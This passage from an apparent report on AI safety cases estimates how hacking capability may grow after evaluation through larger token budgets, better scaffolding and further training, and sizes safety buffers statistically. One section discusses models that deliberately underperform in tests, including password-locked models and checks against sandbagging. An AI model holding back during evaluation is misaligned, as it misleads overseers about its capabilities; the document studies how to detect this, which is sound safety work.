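A scaffold also limits how long a model may keep working. Until recently this limit hardly mattered in hacking tests, because models got stuck early and wasted any extra tokens. AISI and the security company Irregular found that this had changed in models released from November 2025 onwards. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

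Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it over a capability threshold. Suppose each doubling adds four exercises for the example model, and that its score of 30 came from a test at 2 million tokens. At 50 million it would solve between 48 and 49. The larger budget alone would use up the whole allowance for scaffolding on the day of release, before anyone developed a new technique. Testing at the larger budget would have been affordable, since AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

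Extra computation helps more in some settings than in others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with compute budgets well above the usual ones. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and in half the runs they were told whether each answer was right.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
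|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The averages are rough. FrontierMath contributed only 12 problems, and the gain there varied greatly from model to model. The two software benchmarks show small gains partly because their usual budgets are already large, but HealthBench scores barely changed even though the starting budget was small. When METR quadrupled the budget for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code to 32 million tokens, its estimate of the time horizon also hardly changed.

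Hacking is at the other extreme. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed ten models' results on 71 capture-the-flag exercises, and every model was still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, as it can by running an exploit. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when models were told whether they were right, and 9.3 points without that feedback. A hacker usually gets such feedback automatically, because an attack either gets into the system or fails.

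Small token budgets can distort forecasts as well as scores. Using 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, reports that for models of the past year the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. For the most capable models, the larger budget raised the time horizon at 80% success from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a developer that kept testing at the old budget would have underestimated both how capable models were and how fast they were improving.

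Longer tasks also need more tokens. No model completed *The Last Ones*, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. On Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark, in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

Testing every exercise at a billion tokens would be impractical. AISI and Irregular suggest calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This starts high, falls as a larger budget lets more attempts finish, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. The example developer could test at least up to the budget where the cost per success is lowest, and further if the attackers it fears would pay more. It should also expect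 token prices to fall, which would let an attacker with $60 afford a longer run at the end of the year than at the start.

### Separating the shortfall from later gains

Most of these differences would count as elicitation shortfall in a safety case. OpenAI was already using its two settings in ChatGPT and Codex when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3%, so the model could have scored higher that same day. If a developer missed such settings before release and found them six months later, it might record the improvement as six months of progress in scaffolding. It would then underestimate the starting score and overestimate the rate of progress.

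Setting the buffer requires an estimate of how much techniques invented after the test will improve the model's results. One way is to keep an old model unchanged and run it with the best public scaffold from successive dates, at the same token budget. Suppose last year's model solves 20 exercises with the best scaffold from a year ago and 32 with today's. Better scaffolding has then added 12 exercises in a year, and an allowance of 15 looks defensible. Davidson and colleagues recommended tracking gains over time to inform safety buffers, but most recent comparisons test scaffolds against each other without tracking how the best one improved.

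The SWE-bench scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are closer to such a history, because developers kept building new scaffolds for the model. But Anthropic released two versions under the same name, so some of the 20-point spread may come from differences in the weights. Testing an old model can also underestimate the gains from new scaffolds if newer models are better at using them, as they are at using extra tokens.

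Measuring the shortfall itself takes organised effort. METR published guidelines for this in March 2024, based on two separate sets of tasks. Evaluators improve the agent on a development set and then measure it on a test set. They sort the remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them:

- Spurious failures have little to do with ability, such as a refusal, a formatting error or a crash. Evaluators fix these even during the final test, or count the run as a success.
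- Real failures have no obvious remedy, for example when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. Evaluators try to overcome these on the development set but let them stand in the final score.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks and harms others. A model that checks every step may avoid mistakes but run out of tokens. Evaluators may treat these in either way, provided they have tried to fix the most important ones on the development set.

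Evaluators can stop once they have dealt with every spurious failure and all the other major types of failure. If new ones keep appearing, they can stop after dealing with every spurious failure and the five most important causes.

METR intended the result to represent what someone could achieve with a moderate amount of further work, without the evaluators having to do all of it. The score therefore already accounts for some improvements that users have yet to make, and a developer that follows the guidelines should avoid counting them again in its buffer. METR described its categories as informed guesses, since it had not run a full evaluation by this method or confirmed that the types of failure behave as it expected.

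AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) describes how its researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study, keep practice material out of the final test, and report techniques that fail as well as ones that work. AISI also sees promise in using elicitation experiments to forecast future capabilities. This is plausible because a technique that takes specialists a month today may be in a free software package next year, but the forecasts need checking against later scores.

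### Models that underperform in tests

All these methods assume that the model does as well in tests as it can with the prompts and tools it is given. It might not, because its developer trained it to fail particular tasks or because it has learned to behave differently when it appears to be under evaluation. Suppose the example model can solve 50 exercises but solves only 30 in testing. Its real headroom is then 10, which is less than the buffer of 20.

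Trying more scaffolds might not reveal the problem. If the model holds back in each of them, its scores will stay close to 30. This consistency will look reassuring, and the developer will conclude that scaffolding adds little, even though both the starting score and the estimated gain are too low.

Several kinds of evidence can reduce this doubt. METR argues that active elicitation, including fine-tuning, makes it harder for a model to fail the chosen tasks while keeping the underlying skill. Evaluators can also test their methods on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If they cannot bring out the hidden ability without the password, their failure to find an ability in the example model is only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

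A model would normally solve nearly all the easiest tasks and progressively fewer of the harder ones, so METR treats low success on easy tasks as a sign of poor elicitation. It also expects a new model to be at least as good as its predecessors at basics such as following instructions and using tools. METR looks at which runs the evaluators excluded or repeated, because a noticeable drop in the score after such changes suggests that someone is gaming the test. An unusual pattern of results does not prove that a model is holding back, and a model that held back consistently might still produce a normal pattern.

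METR therefore recommends two checks that don't depend on the original evaluators' judgement. A second team can try to improve the score substantially, and the developer can later compare the model's measured performance with its earlier projection. If a second team got the example model from 30 exercises to 42 using only techniques available on test day, the developer would have to correct the starting score to 42 before adding the buffer. The full buffer of 20 would then bring the score to 62, and the inability argument would already have failed.

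## Estimating gains from additional training

The example developer set aside only 5 exercises for additional training and promised a new safety case once that training reached 10% of pre-training compute. This limit measures computation, not capability, so it protects the buffer only if training below it cannot add more than 5 exercises.

### Counting the operations

If the example model matches the one in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, with a trillion parameters and 10^26 operations of pre-training, its limit is 10^25 operations. The developer can convert this into an amount of data using the approximation in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026). Each token takes 6 operations per parameter when a model trains on it and 2 when the model generates it. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts and then trains on them, so each token takes 8 operations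 per parameter. The limit therefore allows about 1.7 trillion tokens of ordinary fine-tuning or 1.25 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning.

Fine-tuning on a few thousand worked hacking solutions needs far less compute. Four passes through 5,000 solutions of 2,000 tokens each use 40 million tokens and 2.4 × 10^20 operations. That is 0.00024% of pre-training compute, and the developer could repeat this fine-tuning 40,000 times before reaching the limit.

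The limit of ten per cent extra compute fits within the allowance of 5 exercises if the compute goes into more of the same pre-training. The compute-equivalent gain would then be 1.1, which is worth less than one exercise if a tenfold increase in training compute adds 20. The allowance corresponds to a gain of about 1.8. However, people who fine-tune a model usually choose data that improves it much more per operation, so the limit may not keep gains within the allowance.

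### Fine-tuning that stays under the limit

Davidson and colleagues estimated what the training behind each technique in their survey cost, as a share of the original training compute.

| What the model trained on | Share of original training compute | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Human checks of each reasoning step, to train a verifier | 0.001% | About 8 in mathematics |
| Demonstrations of web browsing (WebGPT) | 0.01% | About 13 on questions needing long answers |
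| Programming puzzles the model wrote and solved itself | 0.04% | Over 22 in programming |
| Use of a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | 0.1% | Over 20 for arithmetic and facts, none for translation |
| Answers written by stronger models (Orca) | 2.5% | About 10 on a range of tests |
| Scientific papers with their notation intact (Minerva) | 10% | About 5 on easier tests, over 67 on hard mathematics |

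Most of these cost less than 1%, but every one had a gain well above 1.8 on its intended tasks. None of the first five would have triggered a 10% limit.

Google's researchers made Minerva by training PaLM, a general language model, on another 118 gigabytes of scientific text, cleaned in a way that kept the mathematical symbols other methods deleted. This took about 710,000 chip-hours, compared with 7.4 million for pre-training, so it would also have fallen just under the limit. On the hardest tests, the version of Minerva with 8 billion parameters beat a plain PaLM with 540 billion, which had taken about 67 times as much compute. If the example model gained that much, it would solve about 37 more exercises and pass the threshold of 60. On easier tests, the gain was equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute, which would still add 14 exercises, nearly three times the allowance.

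These gains probably overstate what later fine-tuning would do for a finished commercial model. The puzzle-writing model, for instance, had not previously been fine-tuned for programming, and Davidson and colleagues expected a smaller improvement over a stronger baseline. METR's experiment with GPT-4 also supports this, though a little more fine-tuning may still improve skills that a developer has neglected, such as hacking.

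Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* suggests that post-training (everything after the main pre-training run) mostly brings out abilities the model already has, which would explain why a little training can produce large gains. Its author's team raised the average score of a small open model from 35 to 48 without changing most of the pre-training. If that explanation is right, the amount of compute used in post-training is a poor guide to the gain, because the model had already acquired most of the abilities in pre-training.

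### How reinforcement learning changed the proportions

Until 2024, a limit of 10% was far above the compute developers normally used after pre-training. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Developers then learned to train models to reason by rewarding correct solutions. This method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, programming, and hacking exercises where the goal is to find a hidden string.

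Compute for reasoning training grew very quickly. OpenAI used ten times as much for o3 as for o1, released four months earlier. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* contrasts that jump with total training compute, which was growing about fourfold a year. A developer that started at 1% of pre-training compute and kept up OpenAI's pace would reach 10% after four months and 100% after eight. Epoch AI expected growth to slow at about that point, because reasoning training would then make up much of the total. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar jump at xAI, where Grok 4 used ten times the reinforcement learning compute of Grok 3.

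The largest developers disclose little about how they divide compute between pre-training and post-training, but some others have published figures or enough detail for an estimate. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.66 million chip-hours for pre-training and 5,000 for post-training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) puts the post-training budget at more than 10% of the pre-training cost and describes insufficient post-training as a weakness of open models. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used a much larger share of compute for additional training in models it built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* puts Cursor's own training at 85% of the compute for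 the successor model.

| Model | Training counted | Compared with the base model's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | All post-training | 0.2% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Reinforcement learning | Under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Reinforcement learning | Under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning | About 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | All post-training | Over 10% |
| Composer 2 | All of Cursor's training | About 300% |
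| Composer 2.5 | All of Cursor's training | About 570% |

The figures for Phi-4-reasoning, Llama-Nemotron and DeepSeek-R1 are Epoch AI's estimates. Llama-Nemotron scored about as well as DeepSeek-R1 with a far smaller share, partly because Nvidia had first trained it on reasoning that R1 had generated. The share alone therefore doesn't indicate how capable a reasoning model is.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* gives the best available estimate of the gain per unit of compute. Epoch AI compared early reasoning models with their likely predecessors and found a compute-equivalent gain of around 10 on mathematics and science tests, for probably less than 20% more training compute. The estimates for Claude models ranged from 1 to 100 and depend on a guess about which earlier model Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined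 showed essentially no improvement.

A tenfold gain would equal 20 exercises, the example developer's whole buffer. Only part of that gain comes from training, because reasoning models also write much longer answers. Epoch AI's comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking suggests that training and longer answers contribute about equally, so perhaps 10 exercises should be counted in the training allowance. The other 10 should be counted under larger computation budgets, and a developer that has already tested at a large budget should not count them twice.

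Further gains from reinforcement learning may take more computation than earlier ones. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates from OpenAI's results that a developer needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the benefit of using 100 times as much computation per answer. Ord attributes the impressive early gains to starting from a very low base. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on reinforcement learning are thin and that the cost of reaching a given capability falls fast. These objections are a reason not to shrink the training allowance based on Ord's estimate alone.

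In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this question in a controlled setting. They trained small language models on human chess games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning to reward them for solving chess puzzles. Within the range they tested, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added about the same amount to the success rate. The gain was larger for models with more pre-training, and the same pattern appeared in a language model trained on mathematics. So additional training that uses 10% as much compute as pre-training may improve the developer's next model more than it improved the last one.

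Their results also suggest that post-training can do more than bring out existing abilities. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened moves the model already preferred, but on hard ones it sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that the model had almost never chosen. A developer that looks for hidden hacking skill before release might therefore miss skills that a later training run could add.

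### Ten per cent of what?

Suppose a developer writes a safety case for Composer 2.5 as released. Of every 100 units of compute used to train the model, 15 went into the base model and 85 into Cursor's training. If the case allows further training up to 10% of the base model's compute, a new case is needed after 1.5 more units. If it allows 10% of all training compute so far, a new case is needed after 10 more units, over six times as much. The choice of baseline would hardly matter for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which had almost no post-training.

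Both denominators are poor guides to the likely gain from reinforcement learning. If each tenfold increase in this training adds a constant amount, the gain from further training depends on how much the model has already had. For DeepSeek-V3, another 10% of pre-training compute would have been about 53 times its entire post-training budget. For DeepSeek-V3.2, whose post-training budget was already more than 10% of its pre-training compute, the same addition would at most double that budget. If each tenfold increase is worth 8 exercises, a 10% limit would permit a gain of about 14 exercises in the first model and fewer than 3 in the second. This estimate crudely treats all post-training as reinforcement learning, but the difference between the models is large enough to hold despite that simplification.

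An operation spent on reinforcement learning is also not equivalent to one spent on pre-training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model has between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information to learn from per hour of reinforcement learning than per hour of pre-training. Yet reinforcement learning greatly improved the early reasoning models. A developer that adds both kinds of training into one total can therefore see how much compute it used, but not much about what the model learned.

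How a developer labels a training stage can also affect when a new safety case is needed. Before post-training, DeepSeek-V3.2 went through what its developers call continued pre-training, on about 946 billion tokens, or roughly 6% as many as in DeepSeek-V3's original run. If a developer counts such a stage as pre-training, the stage raises the limit on additional compute when it should count towards it. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* avoids this by counting everything after the shared pre-training run as additional compute, including any intermediate stage. A safety case can do the same if it fixes the denominator on the day of the assessment. If the denominator grew after every run, ten successive runs of 9% would each pass and together multiply total compute by about 2.4.

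### Training that a compute count misses

When a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, most of the relevant compute went into the teacher. DeepSeek-V3's 5,000 chip-hours of post-training included learning to reason from DeepSeek-R1, but they exclude the compute used to train R1. Epoch AI leaves open whether a student's total should include its teacher's compute. Including it in a trigger would be impractical, because a customer who fine-tunes on answers bought from another company can't know how much compute that company used. The safety case could instead treat any amount of training on a more capable model's outputs as a reason to retest.

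Davidson and colleagues point out that this method can't improve the most capable models, since they have no better teacher. But the developer of the example model may have a stronger unreleased model, which it could use to improve the released one cheaply.

A related weakness is that an attacker could train a model for a single skill. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, programming and several kinds of agent work, then used their outputs to teach the final model. An attacker would need only one specialist, and could skip the good manners, general knowledge and everything else that a commercial product needs. Still, narrow training does not guarantee a dangerous model. Even after extra training on hacking and biology, gpt-oss performed worse than o3 on average. The safety case needs a similar measurement for its own model, because the share of compute would not have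 predicted this result.

Small updates can add up to a large one. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using its model, turns their reactions into rewards, and releases a new version as often as every five hours. If the example developer trained on two billion tokens each time, one update would use 0.012% of pre-training compute. No single update would reach the limit, but the running total would reach it in a little under six months. The example developer's trigger covers this case because it is based on "total extra training", provided the count restarts only when a new safety case is complete.

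Additional training by outsiders is the hardest to account for, because the developer can't see how much they have done. For example, Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 only after users spotted references to Kimi in the product.

Even with a complete record, a developer would rarely see an outsider reach 10%. Epoch AI's newsletter estimated that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took about 6 × 10^23 operations and cost around $1 million. At that price, 10^25 operations would cost about $17 million, so the attacker with a seven-figure budget whom OpenAI's researchers imagined for gpt-oss would stay under the limit. The developer therefore has to rely on the buffer to cover training by outsiders, and should size it by how much training they can afford.

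### Pairing the limit with a capability test

Compute limits do have two advantages over tests. The developer knows before a training run starts whether it will cross the limit, so it can prepare the new safety case in advance, whereas a test can detect a gain only once the improved model exists. A model can also hide a new skill by holding back during tests, but this does not change the amount of compute used to train it.

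Someone else can also check the compute count. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, calculates compute from the number of chips, their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved, following European Union guidelines. It breaks the total down by training stage and includes the 32 chips that ran a second model to score answers during reinforcement learning. The method still involves judgement, since the developers used chip-efficiency figures measured on the smaller Thomson model for the larger one. But any resulting error is likely to be small compared with the differences in gain between kinds of training.

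Leaving failed experiments out of a compute count does little harm to the trigger for a new safety case, because they don't alter the released weights. But they do affect how much the final run achieves. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a minority of research and development compute at all three companies it examined, including MiniMax and Z.ai. Two runs of the same size may therefore have very different effects, depending on how much experimenting came before them.

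Testing the model after each update catches much of what the limit misses. For example, the developer could keep 25 of its 100 exercises out of all training data and run them on every new version.

| Later training | Compute limit alone | Compute limit and short test |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand worked hacking solutions | Does not fire | Fires if the hacking score rises enough |
| Frequent small updates | Fires when the running total reaches 10% | Can fire earlier, if the score has drifted upwards |
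| A large run on general text | Fires at 10% | Fires at 10%, even if the hacking score has not moved |
| Training by outsiders on their own copies | Does not fire | Does not fire |

The limit is still needed alongside a test because of the large general training run. Further pre-training tends to improve many abilities at once, and 25 hacking exercises would not detect a new ability in biology.

The short test is coarse. One exercise out of 25 corresponds to four out of 100, so the allowance of 5 is little more than one extra success. The developer could run each exercise several times and give the model the full set whenever the short score rises. It also has to compare each version with the one in the safety case. Cursor checks every new version for significant regressions before release, but that kind of check would not flag a model that was getting steadily better at hacking. AISI paid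 about $10 for a long run. At that price, 25 exercises would cost about $250, or about $440,000 a year for a developer that updated its model every five hours. A developer that finds this too expensive can release updates less often.

Before any of this, the developer can check whether its limit on additional training matches its allowance for the resulting gains. It could train copies of the model on hacking tasks with 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% of pre-training compute and test each one. Suppose the copies gain 3, 6 and 9 exercises. If the trend continues, training at the full 10% would add 12. The developer would then have to lower the limit to about 0.05%, where the expected gain is 5, or raise the allowance for training to 12. Together with the 15 exercises allowed for scaffolding and prompting, the higher allowance would bring the model from 30 to 57, leaving a margin of 3 exercises for all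 other errors in the estimate.

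## Setting the size of the buffer

The example developer's forecast was 57 exercises, against a threshold of 60. Whether a margin of 3 is enough depends on how wrong each estimate behind the forecast could be. The developer therefore needs a range for every estimate and a way to combine the ranges.

### The condition the case must meet

An inability argument holds for as long as this is true:

measured capability × elicitation shortfall × later gains < capability threshold

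The multiplication works if the developer expresses capability in effective compute, a measure of training scale that counts both computation and better algorithms. A technique with a compute-equivalent gain of 3 then multiplies the model's level by 3. Users can obtain some gains on the first day, such as those from fine-tuning that the safety case permits, while others build up over time. Let M be the measured capability, E the shortfall, F the immediate gains, g the yearly growth factor for the remaining gains, t the validity period in years and T the threshold. The condition becomes:

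M × E × F × gᵗ < T

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log M + log E + log F + t log g < log T

The hacking developer was already using a form of this sum when it converted gains into exercises and added them up.

The headroom is T divided by M, and the buffer is F × gᵗ. The shortfall also takes up headroom but isn't part of the buffer. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), which treats the release of a robot as a safety case under continuous monitoring, measures margins in a similar way. A robot with a margin of zero still passes but has no headroom. If there is too little evidence to support a margin, the robot goes back through the release procedure, as it would with a negative margin. An AI developer could sensibly adopt the same rule.

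### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A second model's threshold is 18 times its measured level in effective compute, and its developer estimates an elicitation shortfall of a factor of 2. The developer's median estimate is that scaffolding and prompting will improve the model by a factor of 3 per year. Its 90th percentile estimate is 5, meaning it thinks there is a 90% chance that the true factor will be lower. Permitted fine-tuning, which customers can use immediately, adds a further factor of 2 at the median or 3 at the 90th percentile.

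| | Median | In doublings | 90th percentile of each gain | In doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation shortfall | 2 | 1.0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Permitted fine-tuning | 2 | 1.0 | 3 | 1.6 |
| One year of scaffolding and prompting | 3 | 1.6 | 5 | 2.3 |
| Level after one year | 12 | 3.6 | 30 | 4.9 |
| Threshold | 18 | 4.2 | 18 | 4.2 |

The case passes with the median estimates and fails with the cautious ones. Neither result is a good basis for a decision, because the developer has even odds of underestimating the total gain at the median, and a level of 30 or more would usually require both gains to be unusually large.

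To combine the ranges properly, we assume that the gains are independent and lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The 90th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.28 standard deviations above the median. In natural logarithms, the standard deviation is (ln 5 − ln 3) / 1.28, or 0.40, for scaffolding and (ln 3 − ln 2) / 1.28, or 0.32, for fine-tuning. Because the gains are independent, their combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the squares, or 0.51. The 90th percentile of the level after one year is 12 × e^(1.28 × 0.51), or about 23. The threshold of 18 lies 0.8 standard deviations above the median, so the model has about a 21% chance of exceeding it within the year. Its chance of exceeding 30 is under 4%.

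A developer that doesn't want to rely on these assumptions can use the cautious figures and shorten the validity period. Solving 2 × 3 × 5ᵗ = 18 gives t = 0.68 years, or about eight months. The developer has to spend part of that time preparing the next safety case.

### Choosing the unit

Effective compute lets a developer use gains that other people measured on other tests, and Anthropic once stated a sixfold buffer in this unit. It works less well over long periods and for new kinds of ability. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a preliminary study for SaferAI, Lifland, Becker and Campos give the example of a future GPT-6 without internet access. It would probably struggle to beat GPT-4 with access on tasks that require acting online, because no amount of extra training compute is equivalent to an internet connection. They tentatively recommend that future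 work forecast raw performance instead.

The share of tasks solved is the simplest measure of raw performance, but equal gains in ability don't produce equal gains in score. Lifland and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to scores on HumanEval, a test of short programming problems. On their curve, a tenfold increase in compute raises a score of 50% to about 76%, but a score of 90% to only about 97%. A 20-point buffer would therefore be modest in the middle of the range and impossible to use up near the top. For such tests, Davidson and colleagues suggest a simpler buffer, lowering either the success rate that counts as passing a task or the number of passed tasks that signals danger.

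Task length avoids the ceiling if the test includes long enough tasks. In an example protocol for assessing autonomous models, METR (2024) groups tasks into levels, with tasks in each level four times as long as those in the level below. The evaluators average the success rates within each level, add the averages to get L, and convert L into a length of 4ᴸ minutes. A model with success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels, and zero above them, gets L = 3.34 and a length of 1.7 hours. METR wanted an evenly spaced measure like this partly so that developers could state safety buffers in it. Because each level has a fixed weight, evaluators can also add tasks without moving the threshold.

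METR later published a forecast of the time horizon at 50% success, a measure of task length. It estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR repeatedly resampled its data, each time estimating both this model's horizon and how fast horizons were growing across OpenAI's models. It started each projection 60 days early, in case OpenAI had been using similarly capable models internally before the release. At the 97.5th percentile, the horizon reached 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR expected most ways of doing this calculation to give less than 20 hours, which it still considered too short for a model to pose the dangers in question, such as speeding up AI research more than tenfold.

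The projected increase was about 5-fold, and the 20-hour limit was 7.4 times the measured value. The 5-fold increase includes measurement error. It also includes gains from newly trained models, because METR was assessing OpenAI's further development. A developer assessing one fixed model could leave those gains out. METR assumed no algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in compute, but said it couldn't rule either out.

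Three months after that evaluation, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the model's horizon at 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier. A competitor's model had nearly reached METR's worst case for OpenAI two months early. But the range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. The top of that range is 5.5 times the central estimate. In the worked example, the shortfall and the cautious fine-tuning gain leave room for a factor of only 3, so a measurement this uncertain would use up the headroom before any improvement in scaffolding.

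By May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A developer with a 20-hour threshold could not have relied on that test to tell whether its model had crossed the threshold. Whatever unit the threshold uses, the test has to include tasks well above it.

Results can also differ between tests and ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones, and that OpenAI's internal data show much slower growth at 80% success than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If so, a buffer measured in benchmark task length would be larger than necessary for dangers that involve messy work. The developer concerned with hacking should not use a smaller buffer for this reason without data of its own, since an intruder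 can often check automatically whether an attack has worked, which may make hacking more like a benchmark task.

### Choosing the percentile

Whether a 21% chance of crossing the threshold is acceptable depends on the risk that the developer is willing to take. METR's 2024 protocol gives as an example a tolerance of less than a 1% risk of catastrophe over a developer's lifetime of operation, which may mean less than 0.1% from the next few increases in scale. The developer can connect such a figure to the buffer as follows:

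chance of crossing the threshold × chance of catastrophe after crossing < tolerated risk

Suppose the tolerated risk of catastrophe is 0.1%, and a model over the threshold would have a 1% chance of causing one before the developer reacted. Ignoring any risk from a model that stays below the threshold, the developer can accept a 10% chance of crossing it. If the chance of catastrophe after crossing were 10%, the developer could accept only a 1% chance of crossing.

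For the worked example, the validity periods are as follows, assuming that scaffolding improves at a constant but unknown rate.

| Accepted chance of crossing before the case expires | Validity period |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 months |
| 21% | 12 months |
| 10% | 10 months |
| 5% | Just under 9 months |
| 1% | Between 6 and 7 months |
| 0.01% | 3 months |

The cautious calculation, which used the 90th percentile for each gain and gave about eight months, corresponds to a roughly 3.5% chance of crossing, rather than 10%. With five or six separate gains, the same method would make the buffer far more cautious.

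The last row of the table is not very reliable. Buhl and colleagues' example objective was a yearly risk below one in ten million. If a model over the threshold had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance of crossing the threshold would have to stay below one in 10,000. The formula gives a validity period for that chance, but a median and a 90th percentile provide very little information about results that rare. A developer with such a strict objective can't estimate the chance of such extreme gains, so it has to set its threshold well below the level of real danger or add safeguards.

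A developer that has not set a risk target has no basis for choosing one row over another. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) makes this criticism of a Google DeepMind safety case, which argues that the company's models cannot scheme, meaning covertly pursue their own aims. The reviewers found that its detailed evaluations were not linked to specific safety requirements or confidence targets, and concluded that without a risk target the requirements have no "quantitative anchor".

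Measurement needs its own confidence level. If the case requires 95% confidence that the model was below the threshold on test day, evaluators following METR's protocol repeat all the tasks until the 95% range lies below the threshold, with a correction for stopping early. If the range doesn't fall below the threshold, they treat the model as over it. More test runs narrow this range but not the forecast of later gains.

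### Whether gains multiply or overlap

The worked example multiplies the gain from fine-tuning by the gain from scaffolding. If fine-tuning teaches a model to check its own work, a scaffold that makes it do so may add little. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish when people apply several enhancements to the same task, so that the combined gain falls well short of the product. However, they found few studies that report both the separate and combined results.

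In its work on AlphaCode, a system for solving competitive programming problems, DeepMind added six techniques in turn to a model with a billion parameters. The share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%, although three of the techniques slightly lowered the score when added. With all six, a model with 300 million parameters did better than the plain billion-parameter model, which had taken about six times as much compute to train. The six techniques together were therefore worth about a sixfold increase in training compute, and most of the benefit came from two of them.

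Lifland and colleagues turned this intuition into a formula. They sort the gains from different kinds of enhancement from largest to smallest, count the largest in full, raise the second to the power 0.6, the third to the power 0.6², and so on. In the worked example, this reduces the median level after a year from 12 to 2 × 3 × 2^0.6, or about 9. The level with both gains at their 90th percentile falls from 30 to about 19, still over the threshold.

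The exponent of 0.6 is a judgement, and not all the evidence suggests that enhancements overlap. Lifland and colleagues expected LATS, a scaffold that compares possible actions, to make an older method called ReAct redundant. On a test of questions that need several steps, they estimated gains of 400 for LATS, 4 for ReAct, and about 1,850 for the two together, slightly more than the product of 1,600. Multiplying the separate gains is therefore a reasonable default, but the combined gain may exceed it. A developer that wants to use a smaller buffer because two enhancements overlap should test them together on its own model.

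Gains can also be correlated because they share a cause. If AI systems become better at research, they may speed up progress in both scaffolding and fine-tuning, and the developer's two estimates would then both be too low. In the extreme case, where both gains always fall at the same percentile, the 90th percentile of the total is 30 instead of 23, and the chance of crossing within a year rises from 21% to 29%.

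### Uncertainty about the threshold

The condition treats the threshold as known, but experts have to estimate how much capability an attacker needs, and they may be wrong by more than the whole buffer. The developer can include this uncertainty in the same calculation. Suppose its experts' central estimate is 18, but they see a 10% chance that the threshold is 9 or lower. If the developer also models the threshold as lognormal, the chance of crossing it within a year rises from 21% to 29%, and the validity period for a 10% chance of crossing falls from ten months to seven.

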